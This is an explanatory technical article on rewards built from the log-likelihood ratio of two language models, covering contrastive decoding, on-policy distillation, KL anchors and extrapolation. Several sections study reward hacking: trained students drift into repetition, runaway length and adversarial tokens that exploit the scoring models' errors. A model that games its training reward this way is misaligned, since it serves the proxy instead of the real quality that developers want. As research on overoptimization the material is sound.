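# Rewards built from likelihood differences between language models, and what optimizing them produces

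## What is a reward built from two models' likelihoods?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The difference between the log probabilities that two models assign to the same text can serve as a reward, which is a score to increase when generating text or training a model to generate it. Researchers have built such rewards from a large model and a small one, from one model before and after a round of training, and from a teacher model and its student. Because the score comes from two existing models, nobody has to grade the text by hand or train a separate grader. But nobody made either model to judge text, and how well their difference does this depends a good deal on the pair.

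### From token probabilities to the log-ratio

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each token of a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

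Researchers therefore work with logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. A text's log-probability, or log-likelihood, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A difference of 0.69 nats corresponds to a factor of two in probability, and a difference of 2.3 nats to a factor of ten.

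The log-ratio of two models on a text is the log-probability that one gives it minus the log-probability that the other gives it. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \left[ \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here p is the numerator model, whose likelihood earns reward, and q is the denominator model, whose likelihood counts against the text. (Papers call the numerator model the expert, the strong model, the teacher or the tuned policy, and the denominator model the amateur, the weak model or the reference.) Because both log-probabilities are sums over the same tokens, the log-ratio is a sum too, and each token has its own share in it. The probabilities in this example are invented:

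| Token | Numerator model | Denominator model | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| nurse | 0.04 | 0.005 | +2.08 |
| their | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| young | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.69 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00336 | 0.000175 | +2.95 |

The sentence is about 19.2 times as probable under the numerator model as under the denominator model, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2.95. Most of this total comes from the word "nurse". The full stop contributes a negative amount because the denominator model gives it the higher probability.

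The log-ratio only compares a text's probabilities under the two models, so a high log-ratio doesn't imply a high probability. Suppose both models give "Whales are large." a probability of 0.01. Under the numerator model, that sentence is three times as probable as the one in the table, but its log-ratio is zero. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the log-ratio purely as a measurement, summing it over an agent's whole run. It takes a positive total to mean that the run is likelier under the trained model than under the starting model, which doesn't imply that the run is good.

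### Rewards, policies and anchors

The measurement becomes a reward when it is used to train a model that generates text, called the policy. In reinforcement learning for language models, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes it, the policy samples responses, a reward function scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each sampled response contributes a change to the parameters in the direction that would raise its own probability, scaled by the reward. A negative reward reverses the direction.

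In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on the finished answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from October 2025, gives the example of a student model that answers "21" to a maths question and learns that 21 is wrong, but not which step went wrong. A log-ratio of two models' likelihoods gives a score to every token, which is a large part of its appeal as a training signal.

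The log-ratio can be used to train a policy or, with all parameters left unchanged, to choose each next token during decoding. In contrastive decoding, for example, a search procedure runs both frozen models on the text so far, computes the log-ratio of the candidate tokens and keeps those that score well. Unless a rule forbids it, a decoder can in principle select any token in the vocabulary, including tokens that neither model would ever sample. Training is more limited at any one moment because the policy earns reward only for texts it happens to produce. But every update changes what the policy produces next, so its outputs can still change greatly over the course of training. When training ends, the policy runs alone, with the preference built into its parameters.

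How far it has travelled is what KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average log-ratio between them on samples from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\right]$$

If model P answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and model Q gives each answer half the time, the KL divergence of P from Q is 0.37 nats. The divergence of Q from P is 0.51 nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So although a single text can have a negative log-ratio, the expected log-ratio over the numerator model's own samples cannot be negative.

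The divergence over whole responses can also be split up by token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that it equals the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, where the first model writes the text before each position. Both models are therefore compared on text the first model wrote, even if that text is strange.

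Most training on a learned reward subtracts a multiple of this divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximizes the reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The policy instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{anchor}})$$

where r is the reward, π the policy, and the anchor model a fixed model, often the policy's own starting point. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made some response 1,000 times as likely as it is under the anchor model, a log-ratio of 6.9 nats, that response pays a penalty of 0.69. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses the phrase "anchor policy", adds that the penalty keeps samples within the range of text that the reward model can score sensibly, and away from gibberish that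 it happens to score highly.

Some recipes omit the penalty that anchors a model to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops it on the grounds that such a model must move far from its starting point anyway. However, DAPO's reward comes from checking the final answer against a known correct one, while a log-ratio reward includes no such check.

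The penalty is easy to confuse with the reward because it is also a log-ratio, in this case of the policy's likelihood to the anchor model's. The anchor model and the reward's denominator model may be the same or different, depending on the method.

### The pairs in use

The oldest widely used pair is a large model and a small one. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted the log-probabilities of OPT-125M from those of OPT-13B, a model of the same family about a hundred times the size. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, and the hope is that subtraction removes these shared failings and leaves the abilities that come with size.

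Another pair is the same model after and before preference training or reinforcement learning. The comparison is meant to isolate what the training changed, since whatever the model already preferred appears in both terms and cancels. The log-ratio of a trained model to its starting point is called an implicit reward, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, depends on treating it as a reward. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the log-ratio between a 1.5-billion-parameter model after and before reinforcement learning to train other, mostly larger, models. The anchor is the student's own initial checkpoint and the denominator is the small model's, so the method uses four separate models: numerator, denominator, policy and anchor.

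On-policy distillation trains a student on its own samples, with a teacher's log-probabilities as the signal. The teacher is the numerator and the current student is the denominator. People hope that this pair picks out the tokens where the student departs from what a better model would have written. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) accordingly uses the size of a token's log-ratio to measure how much the two models disagree about it. The denominator changes as the student learns. The average reward on the student's own samples is minus the KL divergence of student from teacher, so its maximum is zero, reached when the two distributions are identical. Thinking Machines Lab was able to implement the method by changing one line in an existing training program, replacing the KL penalty's anchor with the teacher. Training can still include an anchor. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy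 Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a weak penalty for moving away from the student as it was before training, while the current student remains the denominator. Of the three pairs, this one is perhaps the most widely used in industry. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent open-weight models whose developers used on-policy distillation.

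The same teacher yields a different reward depending on which model's likelihood is in the denominator. Suppose a teacher and the checkpoint it was trained from both tend to write bulleted lists, while the student writes plain paragraphs. Dividing by the checkpoint's likelihood cancels the tendency towards lists, whereas dividing by the student's likelihood rewards it. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) compares these two log-ratios, teacher over its own starting checkpoint and teacher over initial student, and observes that they typically point in different directions.

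### Two problems

A high log-ratio does not necessarily mean better text, because two models differ in more than quality and the log-ratio reflects all of their differences. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) splits the log-ratio into a part that varies with the true reward and a residual that holds shifts in style, format or subject matter. It also shows that even when the teacher has a higher average reward than the base model, the log-ratio may not push the base model toward higher reward.

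A teacher can be more accurate than the base model and still give correct answers a lower average reward than wrong ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly half the time, split evenly between two equally good formats, A and B. The teacher is correct 60% of the time, using format A in 59% of its answers and format B in 1%. The log-ratio of teacher to base model is +0.86 for a correct answer in format A, −3.22 for a correct answer in format B, and −0.22 for a wrong answer. Averaged over the base model's answers, correct ones score −1.18 and wrong ones −0.22. Correct answers score lower because the teacher rarely uses format B, which the base model uses for half of its correct answers.

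Good text can also score close to zero. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into two tokens. Both models have learned the spelling, so after "unic" each gives the second token a probability near 0.99. The second token's log-ratio is therefore only 0.0006, well below that of many bad continuations.

The second problem is that a high log-ratio may no longer indicate better text when the text was selected for its high log-ratio. A score may track quality across ordinary samples but fail among the highest-scoring ones, which are the ones optimization favors. Lambert describes the general pattern, overoptimization, as a proxy reward that keeps rising while real quality first improves and then declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better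 at earning the reward even on new prompts, and the fault lies in what the reward measures.

Cui and colleagues got both outcomes with the same kind of reward. With one teacher-student pair, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 20.9% to 37.1% and severe repetition never appeared. With another pair, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%, while 99.4% of the trained student's responses hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher's own responses hit the limit 2.1% of the time and never contained severe repetition. Before training, only about 4% of the student's responses had either fault, but the teacher already scored those responses highly, and training made them common.

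This result is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines Lab's earlier claim that the reward in on-policy distillation is "unhackable" because low divergence from the teacher always means behaviour that the teacher assigns high probability to. That is fair as a statement about the teacher's next-token predictions, but those predictions depend on the preceding text, which the student writes. Yu and colleagues found a student repeating "You are a helpful assistant." with a median divergence between student and teacher of 0.0004 nats.

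Text can go wrong under a reward of this sort by becoming degenerate or adversarial. Degenerate text has collapsed into repetition, padding or near-identical answers. For example, one of Yu and colleagues' student models wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Adversarial text scores highly because it exploits an error in one of the scoring models. In a passage where "1961" was a correct continuation, Li and colleagues found that the token "NetMessage" had the highest log-ratio, more than 10 nats, although the large model gave it a probability of only three in a billion.

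A text can be both "degenerate" and "adversarial", because the first term describes what the text looks like and the second describes how it got its score. The remedies still differ. A rule that bars tokens with very low probability under the numerator model excludes "NetMessage" but doesn't stop the student's loop, because each repetition raises the probability the teacher assigns to the next.

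## What text maximizes the difference?

The log-ratio is highest on text to which the numerator model assigns a much higher probability than the denominator model does, even if both probabilities are very small. A policy trained only on this reward moves towards such text. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy has an exact formula, which includes ordinary distillation as a special case and shows how much weight the reward can have before rare tokens dominate.

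### Evidence of authorship

Suppose a text was written by one of two known models, the numerator model p or the denominator model q, and a detector has to identify which. The detector may wrongly attribute at most, say, 1% of q's texts to p. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, within such a limit, no detector correctly identifies more of p's texts than one that compares the likelihood ratio p(y)/q(y) with a threshold. Attributing a text y to p adds q(y) to the false alarm rate and p(y) to the correct detection rate, so the detector should attribute the texts with the highest ratios to p. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applies Neyman and Pearson's lemma to text classification.

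Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of texts, so the log-ratio is the best possible evidence about which of the two models wrote a text. The sentence about whales has a log-ratio of 2.95, which favours the numerator model by 19 to 1. If both models were equally likely beforehand to have written it, the probability that the numerator model did is 95%. Longer texts quickly become easier to attribute. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) shows that, if tokens were independent, the best detector's rate of missed texts would fall roughly as exp(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D is the divergence per token. At 0.05 nats per token, that factor is 0.007 after 100 tokens and 0.00005 after 200.

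This argument holds whether or not the numerator model writes better than the other model. If it wrote worse, the log-ratio would identify its texts just as well, and the highest score would go to a text full of its characteristic faults. Watermarking is a clear example. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator hides in its output so that a detector can recognize it later. In *TANGO* (2026), a watermarking method, the log-ratio of the watermarked model to the same model without the watermark is a sum over pairs of tokens, and it rises by a fixed amount for every pair that fits the pattern. A policy trained on this log-ratio would learn to fill its answers with the pattern, with no benefit to readers.

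For ordinary pairs of models, the log-ratio reflects both authorship and ability. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter student answer 1,024 maths questions eight times each, and computed the log-ratio of a 4-billion-parameter teacher to the student on all 11.3 million tokens. Its absolute value averaged 1.226 nats on style tokens (discourse wording, answer labels, formatting) and 0.347 nats on mathematical tokens. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they still contributed roughly twice as much to the total. When the student was compared with its own pretrained base model, the ratio of the style average to the mathematical average was even higher, at 4.1 to 1. Post-training had made "suppose" and "strategy" more likely, which look like useful habits, but it had also made "verify" less likely.

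The log-ratio measures quality in an ideal case, where the numerator model's texts are the denominator model's texts filtered by a judge who keeps each text y with a probability k(y) that rises with its quality. If the judge keeps a share K overall, then p(y) = q(y)k(y)/K, and the log-ratio is log k(y) − log K, which ranks texts exactly as the judge would. Because k(y) cannot exceed one, the log-ratio cannot exceed −log K. If the judge keeps half of the texts, for example, no text scores above 0.69 nats. The "NetMessage" token that Li and colleagues found scored more than 10 nats. A judge could produce that score only by keeping fewer than one continuation in 20,000, which is not a plausible account of how a large model differs from a small one.

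### The average and the maximum

An invented example with three possible answers to a question is enough to separate the log-ratio's average from its maximum.

| Answer | Numerator model | Denominator model | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.600 | 0.5000 | +0.182 |
| no | 0.399 | 0.4999 | −0.225 |
| maybe | 0.001 | 0.0001 | +2.303 |

The log-ratio averages 0.600 × 0.182 − 0.399 × 0.225 + 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.022 nats over the numerator model's samples, which is the KL divergence of the numerator model from the denominator model. The highest log-ratio, 2.303 nats, is more than 100 times the average, and it comes from "maybe", an answer that both models almost never give. A sample of 100 answers from the numerator model would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Reading samples is therefore a poor way to find out which answer earns the highest reward.

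Because no probability exceeds one, a token's log-ratio is at most the negative log of its probability under the denominator model. A log-ratio of 10 nats therefore means that the denominator model gives the token a probability below 1 in 22,000, but the numerator model's probability could be 0.9 or one in a trillion.

The log-ratio has no upper bound that holds for all pairs of models. It grows without limit as the denominator probability shrinks towards zero with the numerator probability fixed. In theory, language models give every token some positive probability, so each log-ratio is finite, but it can still be arbitrarily large. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places the average and maximum log-ratios in one family of measures, the Rényi divergences. The average is the KL divergence, which has order one, and the maximum is the divergence of order infinity. The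 maximum can be far larger than the average. A text with probability 10⁻¹² under the numerator model and 10⁻³⁰ under the denominator model has a log-ratio of 41 nats, but it adds only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the average.

### Length

A text's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so longer texts can score higher. At every position, each model's probabilities add up to one, so the numerator model must give at least one token as much probability as the denominator model does, or more. A search that may choose any token can therefore always extend a text without lowering its score, and can raise the score wherever the two models' probabilities differ.

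Ordinary samples from the numerator model also tend to score higher when they are longer. At an average of 0.022 nats per token, a 1,000-token response scores 22 nats and a 4,000-token response scores 88, even if the longer one is no better. When the current policy both writes the text and supplies the denominator, each token's expected log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026), which scores responses with a teacher and the policy that sampled them, observes that the sum's magnitude "grows mechanically with response length" and divides the sum by the length. The normalized score is no longer the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the text, so results that depend on the score being that log-ratio no longer apply exactly.

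Many training programs avoid the sum. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that current on-policy distillation usually credits each token with its own log-ratio and ignores those of the tokens that follow, so a token gets no credit for making the response longer. But the special token that ends a response also has a log-ratio, which can be badly wrong. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces runaway length to students and teachers that mark the end of a response with different tokens. The teacher gives the student's end token a low probability only because the teacher uses a different one, but training then suppresses that token and responses keep growing. Treating the two tokens as a single stop action during training brought the length back to the teacher's level. Letting the decoder stop at either token did not, because training still suppressed the one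 the student used.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let a be the anchor model and α the price of drifting from it. For a given prompt, the policy π maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a)$$

The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's samples, so both terms fit inside one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)\,\bigl(p(y)/q(y)\bigr)^{1/\alpha}}\right]$$

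The expression under the fraction bar would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its actual sum over all texts Z, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,a(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the single best policy if Z is finite. It multiplies each of the anchor model's probabilities by the ratio of the two scoring models' probabilities, raised to the power 1/α. Feng and colleagues use this result for whole responses. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for the next token at each position, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) builds the same target for image generators.

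The whole-response and next-token versions generally give different policies. The whole-response optimum raises the probability of a token with a low log-ratio if that token leads to passages with a high log-ratio. The next-token version uses only the immediate log-ratio and renormalizes at every position, so the text that follows a token doesn't affect that token's probability.

The result depends on which models fill the roles and on the reward's weight relative to the penalty, λ = 1/α.

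| Denominator model | Anchor model | Weight λ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model q | None | No penalty | Only the text with the highest log-ratio |
| Fixed model q | The same q | 1 | The numerator model p |
| Fixed model q | The same q | Above 1 | Beyond p, in the direction away from q |
| The current policy | None | Any positive value | The numerator model p |

Without a penalty, the best policy always answers "maybe", whatever model it started from. If several texts tied for the highest score, any mixture of them would be equally good, but nothing else in either distribution matters. Training may take a long time to reach this policy, because a policy that starts as the denominator model says "maybe" only once in 10,000 answers and can't be rewarded for it until it does. The reward for "maybe" is then more than 12 times the reward for "yes".

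When the policy is anchored to the denominator model at a weight of 1, the optimal policy is instead the numerator model, because the formula q × (p/q) simplifies to p. The reward still favours "maybe", but the penalty for departing from q rises by just enough to stop its probability at one in a thousand, the probability the numerator model gives it. The next-token and whole-response versions agree here because every normalizing sum equals one.

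When the weight λ is greater than 1, the policy is proportional to p × (p/q)^(λ−1), where p is the numerator model and q is the denominator model. This policy extrapolates the change from q to p, going past p in the same direction. When λ is between 0 and 1, the policy is between the two models.

If the anchor is a third model, as in Feng and colleagues' method, a weight of 1 returns the anchor adjusted by the difference between the other two models, rather than the numerator model, so no weight is a natural default. Feng and colleagues point out that if reinforcement learning produced the pair, the log-ratio equals the original reward divided by the original penalty coefficient, plus a constant for each prompt. Nobody can recover that coefficient from the two checkpoints. The same α may therefore be conservative with one pair and too aggressive with another, and Feng and colleagues adjust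 it between 0.5 and 2.5 during training.

The last row of the table is ordinary on-policy distillation, which maximizes the average of log p − log π. Yang and colleagues show that this objective can be rewritten as the one in the second row. Subtracting log q from both terms leaves their difference unchanged, but the objective is now a log-ratio reward of p to q minus a KL penalty anchored to q. This works for any q, so distillation can be described as using a reference model, but the choice of that model doesn't affect the objective.

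Changing the reward's weight affects the two versions differently. With the current policy in the denominator, multiplying the reward by four doesn't move the optimum, because an answer's reward falls as the policy gives that answer more often. "Maybe" scores +2.303 when the policy gives it once in 10,000 answers, zero when the policy gives it as often as the numerator model does (once in 1,000), and −2.303 when the policy gives it once in 100. With a fixed denominator model, "maybe" scores +2.303 however often the policy gives it. The training program must therefore keep recomputing the policy's probabilities for the reward to limit itself. If it instead stored the student's initial probabilities and trained against them indefinitely, with no penalty, the result would be the one in the first row.

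Adding an extra anchor penalty to distillation, like the weak one Cui and colleagues add, moves the optimum partway from the teacher back to the anchor.

### How soon a rare token takes over

Extrapolating in the example with the denominator model as anchor gives these shares:

| Weight λ | yes | no | maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.10% |
| 1.25 | 62.4% | 37.5% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 30.4% | 0.95% |
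| 3 | 70.9% | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 46.3% | 9.1% | 45% |
| 8 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 99.98% |

Up to a weight of about 2, extrapolation mostly does what its users want. It strengthens the numerator model's preference for "yes" over "no", and "maybe" stays below 1%. At 3, the share of "yes" is still higher than at 2, so someone tracking only "yes" would see no reason to stop increasing the weight. At 4, the share of "maybe" is almost as high as that of "yes".

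Whether this is a failure depends on why the numerator model makes "maybe" ten times as likely. It may have learned that the question has no definite answer, in which case the increase is its most valuable change and extrapolation is right to amplify it. The increase may equally be noise, and the log-ratio is 2.303 in both cases.

A token takes over roughly when its weight before normalization, p × (p/q)^(λ−1), reaches one. This happens when λ − 1 equals −log p divided by the log-ratio. For "maybe", that is 6.9/2.3, or 3, so it takes over at a λ of about 4. "NetMessage" is some 300,000 times rarer than "maybe" under the numerator model, but its log-ratio is so much higher that it takes over at a λ below 3. Because a very high ratio can more than make up for a token's rarity, contrastive decoding uses a plausibility mask to exclude such tokens.

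Long responses also give such tokens more chances to appear. If each of 1,000 positions offered a token like "maybe", a response would contain one such token on average at a weight of 1, 1.8 at a weight of 1.25 and 9.5 at a weight of 2. Every later token then depends on text that contains them. This may partly explain why real models tolerate less extrapolation than the three-answer example does. Yang and colleagues report gains at 1.25 and instability at 1.5, and they suspect that the student optimizes toward "the peak of the log ratio" on tokens whose scores are too high "due to bias".

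### Why the tail is where the errors are

The log-ratio compares two particular models exactly, since each model's probabilities can be read directly from its output. It is only approximate when people use it to compare what the models were supposed to learn, such as how expert and ordinary writers differ. Each model has learned its probabilities imperfectly, and division magnifies the errors on rare tokens.

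Suppose that "maybe" actually occurs twice in 10,000 answers, and "no" 4,998 times, in the text the denominator model is meant to imitate. The model's probability for each is off by 0.0001. This changes the log-ratio by 0.0002 nats for "no" but by 0.69 nats for "maybe", because the correct ratio for "maybe" is 5 and the model's is 10. At a weight of 4, this raises the share of "maybe" from 9% to 45%. Ordinary training does little to remove such an error, because the loss weights each mistake by how often the token occurs, and this one adds only about 0.00004 nats per answer.

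A related problem arises in density-ratio estimation, where statisticians usually have samples from two distributions but no formula for either. A common approach trains a classifier to tell the samples apart and computes the ratio from its output. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that this typically works when the KL divergence between the distributions is below about 20 nats and often fails badly above that, a failure they called the density-chasm problem.

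The simplest demonstration uses a classifier with one adjustable parameter to compare a very narrow bell curve with one a million times as wide. The classifier can represent the true ratio between the two densities, and finding the best parameter value is trivial, yet with 10,000 samples the best-fitting value was far from the correct one. Over the range tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

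The classifier could meanwhile be almost perfect at telling the samples apart, because identifying the author only requires the log-ratio to fall on the correct side of a threshold. If the true log-ratio is 20 nats and the classifier estimates 40, it still identifies the author correctly. A reward also depends on the size of the log-ratio, so a reward based on this estimate would be twice as large as it should be.

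The analogy with language models is limited because their log-ratio is computed directly, without a classifier, but the scale is still instructive. At 0.022 nats per token, the divergence over whole responses passes 20 nats after about 920 tokens. The standard fix in density-ratio estimation, used by Rhodes and colleagues, is to insert a chain of intermediate distributions between the two and estimate the ratio of each to its neighbour, which is much easier. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) addresses the same problem with a multi-class classifier. Inserting intermediate checkpoints between two language models does not help, because the checkpoints' log-probabilities cancel in the sum, leaving the original log-ratio and its errors unchanged.

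The D²-OPD paper by Fang and colleagues proves that a score can have a small average error over the teacher's own tokens and still be dangerous to extrapolate. For any fixed strength of extrapolation, such a score can move any chosen share of the probability onto tokens the teacher almost never uses. For example, suppose a group of tokens has a combined teacher probability of one in a million, and the score overrates them by 13.8 nats. The root-mean-square error over the teacher's tokens is only 0.014 nats, but a policy that multiplies the teacher's probabilities by the exponential of each token's error gives the group half of its total probability. A test on the teacher's samples would almost certainly miss this problem, so D²-OPD limits how far its target may move from the teacher.

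For images, Xie and colleagues similarly treat the estimate from their pair of models as valid only where the models' supports overlap. For text, this overlap is the set of texts to which both scoring models assign non-negligible probability. Optimization tends to move outside this set, because a log-ratio can be very large only where the denominator model's probability is very small.

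## How does subtracting a weaker model's likelihood change generated text?

Subtracting a second likelihood was first used in neural text generation to make chatbots less dull. The conversation models of 2015 usually gave the most probable reply they found, which was often "I don't know." Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know," with an average log-probability of −0.79, while "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64. Four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies. "I don't know" scores well because it suits almost any question, while probability is split among many equally good specific answers.

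### The mutual-information objective

Li, Galley and colleagues changed what the search maximizes. For a message x and a reply y, the new score is

$$\log p(y \mid x) - c \log p(y)$$

where p(y) is the probability that a language model gives the reply without seeing any message, and c sets how much to subtract. When c is 1, the score is the log-ratio of a model that has read the message to one that has not. This is the pointwise mutual information of message and reply, and it measures how much likelier the reply becomes once the model sees the message. "I don't know" is likely either way, so it scores low. By Bayes' theorem the same quantity equals log p(x | y) − log p(x), so a reply scores well if someone who saw only the reply could guess the message.

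The subtracted term penalizes fluent English along with dull English, because a language model gives high probability to both. With this score, the decoder tended to pick ungrammatical replies, and the ungrammatical parts came mostly towards the end of long sentences. Li, Galley and colleagues had expected a c below 1 to prevent this, since bad grammar should lower a reply's score through the first term more than it raises it through the second. That only works if the two models give a garbled reply roughly similar probabilities. Suppose c is 0.5 and a garbled reply has a probability of one in a million given the message and one in a trillion without it. Its score is −13.8 + 13.8, or zero. A sensible reply with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05 scores −0.8, so the decoder prefers the garbled one.

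One remedy was to subtract only for the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence, and let the ordinary model finish it. Another was to generate a long list of candidates by ordinary search and rerank them with a second model that predicts the message from the reply. Ordinary search rarely produces ungrammatical candidates, so the reranker rarely has the chance to pick one. Contrastive decoding later restricted the candidates in a similar way at every token.

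On film dialogue, subtraction raised BLEU, which measures overlap with the real next line, from 1.28 to 1.74 and more than tripled the proportion of distinct words. On Twitter conversations, the reranking version raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22, and human judges preferred it to the baseline by a small but statistically significant margin. The researchers had told the judges to favour specific replies over generic ones, so their preference mainly confirms that the objective had its intended effect.

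### Contrastive decoding, step by step

Seven years later, Li, Holtzman and colleagues proposed contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model as the denominator, to address a similar problem. When GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, always chose its most probable next token, 71% of the four-word sequences in its output were repeats. The rate was still 40% for the far larger GPT-3 Davinci. Random sampling avoided this repetition, but the text tended to drift off topic.

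The decoder repeats these steps for every token:

1. Both models compute next-token probabilities. The large model reads the whole prompt, while the small one reads only the prompt's last token and whatever the decoder has written since. The log-ratio therefore also rewards staying on the prompt's topic, much as the 2015 objective did.
2. The decoder adjusts the small model's temperature. A model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token and converts these scores to probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the small model's favourite tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out.
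3. A plausibility mask removes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a fraction α of that model's top probability. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1.
4. The decoder computes the log-ratio of each remaining token.
5. Beam search adds these scores up along several partial texts at once. It extends each text, keeps the five with the highest totals and discards the rest.

The small model's temperature affects which tokens the subtraction penalizes. At a very high temperature, its distribution is almost uniform, so the decoder subtracts nearly the same amount from every token and again searches for the most probable text, which is repetitive. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for the GPT-2 pair and 1.0 for the OPT pair, and quality varied little around those values.

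The mask handles both of the paper's problem tokens. The large model gives "1961", the correct continuation, a probability of 0.1, so the threshold at that position is at least 0.01. "NetMessage" has the highest log-ratio but falls below the threshold by a factor of more than three million. The second half of "unicorn" has the opposite problem, a log-ratio near zero. But the large model gives it a probability of about 0.99, so the other tokens share only about 0.01 and none can reach the threshold of 0.099. The decoder therefore writes "unicorn" regardless of the log-ratio. With α at 0.1, the mask leaves a single candidate whenever the top token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α), or about 91%. In the three-answer example, the mask removes "maybe", and the decoder answers "yes".

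The mask removes fewer tokens when the large model is unsure. The tokens that pass are ranked only by log-ratio, so a token with 7% probability under the large model beats one with 60% if its log-ratio is higher. Beam search also puts predictable words at a disadvantage. A partial text that must complete the word "unicorn" gains almost nothing at that step, while another may gain a whole nat and push it out of the top five.

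### What the output looks like

Li and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction, and had them write 256 more tokens. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, with GPT-2 small as the denominator model:

| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
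| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Contrastive decoding, sampling instead of search | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Contrastive decoding, no mask | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Diversity measures how little a text repeats word sequences. MAUVE compares the generated texts as a group with human-written ones. Coherence measures how close a continuation is in meaning to its prompt. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens, here those that together make up 95% of the probability.

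Without the mask, the generated text is gibberish, but it gets a perfect diversity score because it never repeats itself. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens are on average, rose from about 18 to about 200,000. The log-ratio alone is therefore unusable as a search objective, at least with this pair of models, and measuring only diversity would not have revealed the problem.

Compared with nucleus sampling, contrastive decoding mainly helped text stay on topic in human evaluations of GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B. On average, judges chose contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and as more fluent 1.4 times as often. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, 49% of fluency judgments favoured nucleus sampling and 40% favoured contrastive decoding.

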